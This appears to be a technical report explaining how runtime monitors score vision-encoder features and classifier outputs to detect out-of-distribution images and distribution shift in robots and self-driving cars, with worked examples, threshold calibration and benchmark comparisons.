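# Monitoring a vision encoder's internal features to detect distribution shift in deployed agents

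## What does it mean to monitor a vision encoder's features?

Robots, drones and self-driving cars increasingly act on the output of a neural network that processes their camera images. The first part of that network is usually a vision encoder, which turns each image into a long list of numbers called features, and the rest of the system works from those numbers. Engineers train the network on a finite collection of images, but after deployment the camera also captures images unlike those, with fog, a scratched lens or an animal that never appeared in training. The network ordinarily produces an answer anyway, since most designs have no way to withhold one. A runtime monitor runs beside the network and raises an alarm when the answer looks untrustworthy. A feature monitor computes that alarm from the encoder's features, while the main alternative uses the network's final answer.

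Larger networks have not removed the need to monitor for distribution shift. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 552-billion-parameter model as the base for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. The VLA succeeded 96.8% and 98.6% of the time on two task suites from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings in those suites without retraining the VLA, its average success rate fell to 45.1%. The smaller models in the comparison did even worse.

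### From camera to action

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a much-studied robot policy with 7 billion parameters that learned from 970,000 demonstrations. When the policy is told to "put eggplant into pot", the camera frame first enters its vision encoder, which consists of two networks side by side, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each network returns 256 vectors, one per patch of the image, and the system joins the two sets, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). DINOv2's features hold fine spatial detail, useful for locating an object, while SigLIP's correspond more closely to words and concepts, according to *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025). A small network called a projector converts the joined features into the input format of a language model. The language model processes them together with the instruction and outputs seven numbers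 that describe the next small movement of the robot's hand. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

ScaleVLA replaces the last step with a separate action head, which produces an action chunk (a short sequence of future movements). On LIBERO the chunk has 16 movements, and the robot carries out eight of them before the network encodes a new image, so one misread frame can affect eight movements in a row.

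A self-driving car has more sensors but a similar structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post by the robotaxi company, describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings (another word for features). A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory for the car, which a separate onboard validation layer checks.

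A monitor can measure the input image, the features or the output. Two surveys, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), sort the methods this way. The European aviation regulator EASA names the same three places in its guidance and calls the features the "situation representation". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that only the input and the output have established monitors so far.

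A monitor on the image can be simple. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each frame, and rejects the frame if any value falls in the extreme tail of the training data. It needs no access to the network. Ferreira and colleagues write that simple image statistics are good at catching sensor defects and bad weather but poor at catching a new kind of object. A feature monitor compares the numbers the encoder produces for a new frame with those recorded on normal data. An output monitor uses class probabilities or, in a robot policy, the actions.

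Papers differ in where they draw these boundaries. Dario and colleagues also built what they call a monitor of internal features, but they took its values from the logits, the detector's raw class scores. Ferreira and colleagues classify logit scores as outputs, and from here on this report does too. Robotics researchers often read features well downstream of the encoder. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, read them from the language model inside OpenVLA while it was generating an action. "Features" in this literature can therefore mean anything from purely visual representations to a partly computed action.

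### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs in kind from the data the model was trained on, and in-distribution otherwise.

Under semantic shift, the input shows something outside the model's categories. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene. Cityscapes has no category for dogs, so the network has no correct label for a dog crossing the road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a robot example, in which a warehouse robot meets a new type of obstacle.

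Under covariate shift, familiar things look different. The distribution p(x) of images *x* changes, while p(y | x), the rule that connects images to their correct labels *y*, stays the same. This happens when a car whose vision model learned from daytime pictures drives at night. Mahato and Ren produced the same kind of shift for a simulated robot by covering part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle. The objects, task and simulated physics stayed the same, but the policy's successes fell from 57 in 100 attempts to 17.

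An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, typically with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues cite the example of black lines painted on a road so that a car's vision model mistakes them for lane markings. An attacker might target a robot arm by leaving a printed pattern on the table, computed to draw the gripper towards the wrong object.

Authors do not agree on these names. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known things in odd forms, such as an overturned truck. The definitions above follow *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of OOD detectors for image classifiers. Its fuller test treats flagging covariate shift as a mistake, so a detector should not flag a blurry picture of a dog, which still shows a dog, but an engineer responsible for a car in fog may well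 want that alarm.

### Unfamiliar, wrong or changed

Whether the alarm in the fog is a mistake depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. There are at least three possibilities: an unfamiliar input, an error the model is about to make, or a change in the stream of inputs.

The first two can easily differ. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test pictures of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. As they increased the brightness, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in that sequence shows when the pictures become OOD. They look plainly odd at the second level, where the classifier still gets 80.4% of them right.

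They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which nobody can build, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Across two network designs and nine datasets of unknown categories, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because classifiers also fail on familiar images. It missed more with covariate shift and adversarial input, where it also rejected many correct answers. That cannot happen with unknown categories, because no answer is correct for them.

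The runway experiment shows how large that waste can be. In medium artificial fog, the detector of Dario and colleagues still handled about 74% of the images correctly, but their image monitor rejected most of these. Images that were handled correctly but rejected made up 58.7% of the whole set. The monitor correctly flagged the fog as unfamiliar, but it was nearly useless for predicting the detector's errors in these conditions. For this reason, Guérin and colleagues want researchers to score every monitor by the model errors it catches, a task usually called failure detection.

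Detecting a shift in the stream requires different evidence from judging a single frame. One strange frame may be a rare event in an unchanged world, and Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, argue that no one can claim a distribution has shifted without several samples. Conversely, a lens that clouds slightly each day may never produce a frame that looks alarming by itself, even as the average across frames moves steadily away from normal.

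A per-input alarm judges one frame and can trigger an immediate reaction, such as braking. An alarm about a stream pools many frames or many runs, usually with a control chart, which tracks a running statistic and signals a change when it crosses set limits. Luo and colleagues treat each run of a robot as one data point. Their method is meant to inform later deployments and to prompt a manufacturer to improve the software before a gradual change causes failures, and they say it is not meant for emergencies within a run. Both kinds of alarm can use the same features. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) computes one score per image, uses it to flag individual images, and plots it over time to follow drift.

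Frames pooled from a moving machine are not independent. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that successive frames resemble one another and that a car may meet a single kind of weather on an entire trip. A hundred foggy frames in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred from different days, and a method that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

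### Two numbers for comparing detectors

Most monitors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Researchers mostly compare detectors using AUROC and FPR95.

A monitor might score 25 camera frames, 20 familiar and 5 OOD, giving higher scores to stranger frames. Nineteen of the familiar frames score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19, and the twentieth, which has sun glare, scores 30. The OOD frames score 4.5, 21, 22, 25 and 40.

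AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the OOD frames are the positives, and pairing each of the 5 with each of the 20 familiar frames makes 100 pairs. The OOD frame at 4.5 ranks above 4 familiar frames, those at 21, 22 and 25 each rank above 19, and the one at 40 ranks above all 20. The detector therefore ranks 81 of the 100 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. Failure detection uses the same calculation, with errors in place of OOD frames.

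FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. A threshold of 20 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar frames, which is 95%. It also accepts one of the five OOD frames, the one at 4.5, so FPR95 is 20%.

Papers differ on which group they call "positive", and the choice can change FPR95 a great deal. The calculation above treats familiar input as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD input as positive, so their threshold must catch 95% of the OOD frames, and the false positives are familiar frames flagged by mistake. In the example, catching 95% of five OOD frames means catching all five, including the one at 4.5. A threshold that low also flags 16 of the 20 familiar frames, so the same detector has an FPR95 of 80% on the same frames. AUROC stays at 0.81 under either convention, provided the direction of the score is flipped along with the labels. From here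 on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and lower is better.

Neither figure measures how often the alarm would go off in use. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames rejects the other 5%, which at ten frames a second means one false alarm every two seconds on average. That setting is convenient for comparing methods, but a working robot needs a much stricter threshold or a rule that pools frames. By contrast, the stream test of Luo and colleagues has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm if nothing has changed and the order of the runs carries no information.

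### The case for each side

Sinha and colleagues note that a classifier's softmax output is often confidently wrong on OOD data, which is a reason to monitor its features. The softmax, the classifier's last step, rescales its logits into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known categories. It has to divide the probability for the dog's pixels among those categories, and "road" or "person" can get nearly all of it. The features are computed before this step and contain far more numbers than the output, so they may still show that the dog is unusual.

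*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes discarding a network's position estimate when the internal features it is normally based on are missing. The features can be missing even when the runway image looks valid and the estimate is confident, so checking only the image and the output would not reveal the problem.

A robot policy's movement commands may not come with probabilities, in which case an output monitor has to construct its own measure of uncertainty. Mahato and Ren did this by shifting the image slightly several times and measuring how much OpenVLA's actions varied, which requires extra runs of the policy.

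On the other hand, only the output affects what the agent does. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed and a nearby tree. The bird may be more unfamiliar, but the tree is the one that can make the drone crash. An unfamiliarity score doesn't account for distance or the planned path, but a check on the trajectory can.

Errors can also arise after the features are computed, when the policy turns them into actions. *ProbeAct* (2026) examined 300 simulated episodes in which a variant of OpenVLA faced rearranged objects. In the failed episodes, a small readout attached to the policy's internal features still located the target to within about 10 to 12 cm, but the gripper closed 34.9 cm from it. A monitor that checks only whether the features look familiar may miss such a failure, but one that compares the readout with the action would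 detect it.

A feature alarm is also hard to interpret. Dario and colleagues argue that the features mix information about the image with the model's own processing of it, so an anomaly may come from a strange input or from an ordinary input that the model has processed incorrectly. The engineer must also decide which layer to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for this, and the best layer and method varied across datasets.

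## How is a feature vector turned into an alarm?

Before deployment, an engineer runs familiar images through the network and stores a summary of their features. A formula then measures how far each new image's features are from that summary and gives a single number, the feature score. An output score doesn't require a stored summary because it is computed only from the model's current output. Most of these formulas come from research on image classifiers, so they often require classes and logits, which many robot policies lack.

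### Choosing a layer and pooling it

The usual choice is the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, it holds 2,048 numbers.

Earlier layers can carry useful evidence too. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) scored images at several depths of a network trained on CIFAR10. Early layers often separated unfamiliar and adversarial images from familiar ones better than the final features did, so they used a weighted sum of the scores from all layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) object that such fitting needs examples of abnormal input, and that weights tuned to one kind of abnormality can miss others.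 Their method needs only familiar images. For each layer, it computes one number that measures how much the features point towards the class averages. It treats an image as suspicious if its sequence of numbers matches the average training sequence poorly.

A layer's raw output is often too large to use directly. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with many channels at each, and pooling reduces each channel to one number. Lee and colleagues took each channel's average over the grid, while Dadalto and colleagues took its maximum. On a 7-by-7 grid, a small object that affects only one position has 1/49 of the weight in the average, but it can set the maximum by itself, and so can noise at one position. For vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, Dadalto and colleagues used the class token, an extra vector in which the network gathers information about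 the whole image. OpenVLA's encoders pass on a separate vector for every patch, so anyone monitoring them must decide whether to average the patches or score them separately.

Some recent methods use features from networks other than the one that does the task. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026) pools activations from one or two layers of a frozen diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses several encoders because each was sensitive to a different type of shift.

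### Measuring distance from familiar features

Lee and colleagues treat each class as a cloud of points in feature space. For a feature vector *z*, their score takes three formulas:

μ_c = the average of *z* over the training images of class *c*

S = the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, using the mean of each image's own class

D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

S is the covariance matrix shared by all classes, and it measures how widely the features spread around their class means in each direction. D_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c*, and the feature score is the smallest D_c over all classes. Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so a deviation of 1 counts 25 times as much in a direction with variance 0.04 as in one with variance 1.

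The reason to expect this to work is a link with the softmax. If each class's features followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same covariance, the ideal classifier would be a softmax over linear logits. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, give its weights as S⁻¹μ_c and its biases as −½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c plus the logarithm of the class's frequency. Trained networks end in a linear layer and a softmax, so Lee and colleagues reasoned that their features might be Gaussian. But other distributions lead to the same kind of classifier, so the softmax doesn't imply Gaussian features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on each class's features, which failed it.

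A label-free version drops the classes and uses one overall mean μ₀ and one overall covariance S₀. Its score is D₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀). It suits robot policies because their training images usually have no class labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) applies it to frozen general-purpose encoders and adds a small constant to the diagonal of S₀, which keeps the matrix invertible even if the features barely vary in some directions.

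The relative Mahalanobis distance, from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), is the smallest value of D_c(z) − D₀(z) over all classes c, where D_c is the distance to class c and D₀ is the label-free distance. Both distances grow by about the same amount in directions where all classes look alike, so the subtraction cancels that growth and leaves mostly the contribution of directions that distinguish classes.

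Nearest-neighbour scoring doesn't assume that the training features follow a particular distribution. Sun and colleagues store the features of the training images, each scaled to length 1. The monitor scales a new image's features the same way and uses their distance to the *k*-th closest stored vector as the score. They used *k* = 50 for CIFAR10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. With *k* reduced to 10, a random 1% of the ImageNet features worked about as well as the full set, which makes the method more practical on a robot with limited memory.

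### Learning a density

A more flexible approach trains a second network to estimate p(z), the probability density of familiar features, and flags images where it is low. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, use a normalizing flow, an invertible network *f* that maps the features to a standard Gaussian with density *q*:

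log p(z) = log q(f(z)) + log |det(∂f/∂z)|

The last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or compresses the space around *z*. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies the same idea to medical images.

Fitting the density more closely can make the detector worse. Cook and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR10 features and tested it against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. AUROC fell from 96.1% at the start of training to 84.4% after 999 further passes through the data. The house numbers also became more likely under the model, and the CIFAR10 test images moved away from the training images. They therefore stop training after one pass.

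A good density estimate may not be enough, because the best possible ranking of inputs uses the ratio p_out(z)/p_in(z), the density of unfamiliar features divided by that of familiar ones. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that ranking by low p_in alone is optimal if unfamiliar features are spread uniformly, since the numerator is then constant, but nobody knows whether they are. Uniformity also depends on the coordinates. Stretching one region of feature space threefold along one axis cuts the density there to a third, so the same image can go from high density to low density. The ratio stays the same because both densities change by the same factor. The relative Mahalanobis distance is based on such a ratio, with the density of all training features used in place of p_out.

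### Why feature length matters

The length of a feature vector, ‖z‖, reflects how strongly the network responds to an image. Cook and colleagues separate length from direction by writing the logits, without their biases, as ‖z‖(Wᵀẑ), where W holds the classifier's weights and ẑ is the feature vector scaled to length 1. The term Wᵀẑ measures how well the feature's direction matches each class, and ‖z‖ multiplies those scores, so longer features generally produce more confident predictions.

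The plain Mahalanobis distance can be a poor measure of unfamiliarity when feature vectors vary widely in length. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined a SwinV2 vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The lengths of its feature vectors varied much more, both within and between classes, than they would if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance. Images with longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not they were familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors and passed as normal.

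Short feature vectors can pass the monitor because D_c(z) approaches μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c as *z* shrinks towards zero, whatever direction *z* points in. If that value is below the alarm threshold for any class, the monitor accepts every sufficiently short vector. Plain black or single-colour images often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. With the SwinV2 model, the plain distance failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images of this sort, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each failed test.

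Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, replaces *z* with the unit-length vector ẑ = z/‖z‖ before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. With this change, the SwinV2 model failed none of the 17 tests, and detection improved in 41 of 44 ImageNet models. Two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced features of fairly consistent length, so normalization had little to correct.

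Nearest-neighbour scoring also needs scaling, but for a different reason. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images had longer features than unfamiliar ones. Two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions, so without scaling, familiar images could look unfamiliar. Scaling reduced FPR95 by 61 percentage points in their ImageNet test. Müller and Hein found that familiar images don't always have longer features, which is a good reason not to use length alone as an alarm.

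### Scores from the output

For a classifier with logits l_1, l_2 and so on, the common output scores are:

MSP = max_c exp(l_c) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

maximum logit = max_c l_c

energy = −log Σ_j exp(l_j)

A low MSP, a low maximum logit or a high energy is suspicious.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. The MSP is a poor direct measure of confidence, as they noted, but a detector only needs it to rank inputs correctly. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the MSP ranked the two groups correctly about 90% of the time.

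The MSP can also be low for harmless reasons. A classifier with many similar classes divides its probability among them, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). A clear photograph of a dog might get a logit of 10 for each of two near-identical breeds and much lower logits for everything else. The MSP is then only 0.5, even though the classifier has narrowed the dog down to two breeds. The maximum logit is still 10, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it.

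Energy combines all the logits but is usually close to the negative of the largest. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive an exact relation between the three scores:

log MSP = energy + maximum logit

Familiar images tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels some of the evidence. Liu and colleagues compared a CIFAR10 image with a photo of a house number. The classifier's top probabilities were nearly identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

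### Two points on which the scores disagree

Feature and output scores can give opposite results, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian features with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and each class has variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.04 along the second. The weight formula above gives logits of 2z₁ − 2 and −2z₁ − 2, where z₁ is the first coordinate. Their difference is 4z₁, and the second coordinate has no effect on the classifier.

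At the point (2.5, 1), the logit difference is 10 and the top probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995. The squared distance to the nearer mean is 0.5²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 25.25. For Gaussian features in two dimensions, 95% of familiar points lie within a squared distance of 5.99 from their own class mean, so the feature score flags this point. For example, if the second coordinate responded to fog and the training images contained almost none, (2.5, 1) could be a foggy image that the classifier assigns to a class with near certainty.

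At (0, 0), both classes get probability 0.5, the lowest value the MSP can take here. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar points would be about 0.85, so the MSP flags this point. The squared distance to either mean is 2²/1 = 4, which is below 5.99, so the feature score accepts it. The point is not very unusual, but any prediction there is a guess. An engineer who wants to predict errors would want an alarm here, but one who only wants to detect unfamiliar input might not.

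| Score | (2, 0), a class mean | (2.5, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9997 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Energy | −2.00 | −3.00 | 1.31 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 25.25 | 4 |
| Label-free squared distance | 0.8 | 26.25 | 0 |
| Relative distance | −0.8 | −1 | 4 |

All three output scores rank (2.5, 1) as more familiar than the exact centre of a class, and so does the relative distance, even though it uses the features. The second coordinate cancels out of the relative distance because both classes have the same mean and spread there, and the lowest relative distance any point can get is −1. The label-free distance ranks (0, 0) as the most typical point possible because it is the average of the two classes, even though it falls in the gap between them.

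### What the logits leave out

A classifier computes its logits from the features by l = Wᵀz + b, where *b* holds the biases. Any score based on the logits is therefore also a function of the features. The logits cannot contain any information about the image that the features lack. This is the data-processing inequality, I(x; l) ≤ I(x; z), where *x* is the image and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

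The logits often contain less information than the feature vector. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that a feature vector can change in some directions without changing any logit, as with the second coordinate in the example. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 maps 512 features to 10 logits, so at least 502 independent directions have this property. The paper also cites an experiment that altered images drastically while moving their features only along such directions. The resulting images resembled nothing in the training data, but the classifier remained highly confident. The softmax discards more information still, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

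Converting features to logits doesn't always lose information. The small Swin transformer that Cook and colleagues tested has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so one could generally work out the features from the logits. The MSP would still lose information, but only because it reduces the 1,000 logits to one number.

The inequality is also a weak argument for monitoring features, because the features cannot contain more information about the scene than the image does, so the same reasoning would favor monitoring the raw pixels. Cook and colleagues report that flows trained on pixels detect OOD inputs poorly, because they learn low-level pixel patterns rather than what the image shows. The inequality limits only the best possible score. A real monitor uses a fixed formula, chosen without knowing what unfamiliar input will look like, and information that the formula handles badly can make the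 monitor less accurate.

Ren and colleagues show this with CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, as the familiar input and CIFAR10 as the unfamiliar input. They split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions. The unfamiliar images had clearly larger distances in the 120 directions where features varied most. In the remaining directions the two groups looked the same, but those directions still added a large, noisy amount to the total. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for the MSP and 81.0% for the relative distance, which suppresses the uninformative directions. A classifier's weights can suppress them in a similar way, because training with labels rewards only the directions that help tell classes apart.

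Kamoi and Kobayashi found almost the reverse with CIFAR10 as familiar input and house numbers as unfamiliar. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But for detecting house numbers, a distance computed from those 503 directions alone did as well as the full distance, with an AUROC of about 94%, while the top nine gave 88%. The results probably differ because of the type of unfamiliar input. House numbers differ from CIFAR10 photographs in their general appearance, which the classifier can ignore. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are similar photographs of different things, so the useful evidence is in the directions that distinguish objects. An engineer who doesn't know which kind to expect has good reason to use both sorts of score.

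### Combining features and logits

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a feature score to the classifier as if it were one more class. Wang and colleagues first find the directions in which the training features vary most, and treat everything outside them as residual. For a new image, the monitor measures the length *r* of the residual part of its features and multiplies it by a constant α. They choose α so that αr is, on average over training images, as large as the maximum logit. The result is a virtual logit for an "unfamiliar" class, and the score is that class's softmax probability:

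ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_j exp(l_j))

Ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by αr + energy. An image is therefore suspicious if its features leave the usual directions, if its logits are low, or both.

A sum of two scores can miss inputs that one of them would catch alone. In the two-dimensional example, with the first coordinate as the one main direction, α is about 12.7. The sum αr + energy is 9.7 at (2.5, 1), far above normal. At (0, 0) it is only 1.3, and more than a quarter of familiar points score higher. ViM would flag (2.5, 1) but miss (0, 0), because ordinary variation in the residual outweighs the effect of the weak logits. Two separate alarms would catch both points but raise more false alarms.

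### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a percentile. An engineer scores a set of familiar images and picks the value that 95% of the scores fall below, or 99% for fewer false alarms. This method needs no unfamiliar images and, unlike the limit of 5.99 in the example, doesn't require the features to be Gaussian. In several models, Müller and Hein found many more extreme feature values than a Gaussian predicts, so a Gaussian limit could give far more false alarms than intended.

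The threshold should be set on images that were not used to build the score. A learned density tends to be higher on its own training images, and in nearest-neighbour scoring a stored training image is its own closest neighbour. Either effect makes training images look more typical than new images of the same kind, so a threshold set on them is too strict and ordinary images trigger the alarm.

A threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate overall can still give too high a rate for some classes. When Müller and Hein set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet test images, the images rejected by the plain Mahalanobis distance came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. With normalised features, they came from 728. A robot that often handles objects from the badly modelled classes would have a false-alarm rate far above 5%.

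Conformal calibration turns the percentile into a guarantee. Given *n* held-out familiar scores and a target false-alarm rate a, the engineer sorts the scores from low to high and sets the threshold at position k, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 held-out scores and a target of 5%, *k* is 95. If the new input is drawn the same way as the held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th-lowest held-out score only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any score, even one that fits the features poorly.

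A target false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out scores, and a target of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer scores, *k* is larger than *n*, and the guarantee holds only if the monitor never raises an alarm.

The symmetry argument also fails for frames from a single video, because they resemble one another. For a robot, a better unit is the whole run. The engineer records the highest score in each of 99 normal runs and uses the 95th smallest of these maxima as the threshold. If new normal runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, the chance that a new run contains any alarm is at most 5%, however many frames it has. This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set of 99 runs can do somewhat worse. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so even a score made of random numbers, which detects nothing,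 would satisfy it.

The same held-out scores let the engineer combine monitors whose scores have different units. For each monitor, the engineer converts the new score into a p-value, (1 + the number of held-out scores at least as high)/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out scores. A p-value of 0.01 means at most about 1% of familiar inputs score this high. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* builds on Tippett's test, which takes the smallest p-value across monitors, so one encoder can trigger the alarm even if the others' p-values are high. Each extra monitor adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold must be stricter. With two monitors, raising the alarm only when at least one p-value is 0.025 or less keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 5%.

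## Do feature scores beat output scores on image benchmarks?

In most recent ImageNet tests, a well-chosen feature score beats the standard output scores. The margin depends heavily on how the classifier was trained and how closely the unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. On the hardest test so far, it is only a few percentage points.

### No single winner

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 partly because researchers had been testing detectors on different datasets and sometimes tuning them on the test images. They compared about 40 methods, using separate validation images for tuning. For each set of familiar images, they split the unfamiliar ones into a near group and a far group. When CIFAR10 is the familiar set, the near group shows objects from other categories, and the far group shows digits, textures and scenery.

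ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which unfamiliar images count as near. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the unfamiliar image sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The near group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group comes from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

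The table gives AUROC in percent for the near and far groups. The CIFAR10 classifier is a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet classifier a ResNet-50.

| Score | CIFAR10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
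| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On CIFAR10, nearest-neighbour scoring beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on both near and far images. On ImageNet, it was five points better than the MSP on far images but five points worse on near ones, where the plain Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. ASH is partly a feature score and partly an output score, because it alters the features and then computes an energy score from the resulting logits. It came last in the table on CIFAR10 and first on ImageNet.

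The results also depend on the network and its training images. ASH was much less accurate on two vision transformers than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance worked better on them. Training the ResNet-50 on images distorted by a method called AugMix raised ASH's near-group AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, a gain larger than the original gap between ASH and the MSP.

One consistent advantage of output scores is that they take almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour search, among other methods, could increase running time by orders of magnitude.

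### Blurred and restyled images

In all of those tests, the familiar images look much like the training set. Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test adds covariate shift to the familiar side by including 10,000 corrupted ImageNet pictures, covering 15 kinds of damage at five severities, plus a set of restyled pictures and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. A detector has to accept all of these and still flag images from unknown categories.

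Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near group. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), an output score, fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. SHE, which uses stored features of training images, fell from 73.8% to 61.2% on the near group and from 90.9% to 83.0% on the far group. SHE still led MSP by 10.7 points on the obviously foreign images of the far group, but neither score could reliably tell a damaged picture of a known object from a clean picture of an unknown one.

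MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, had the smallest drop. Its near-group AUROC fell from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-group result was 69.7%, from SHE on a network trained with AugMix.

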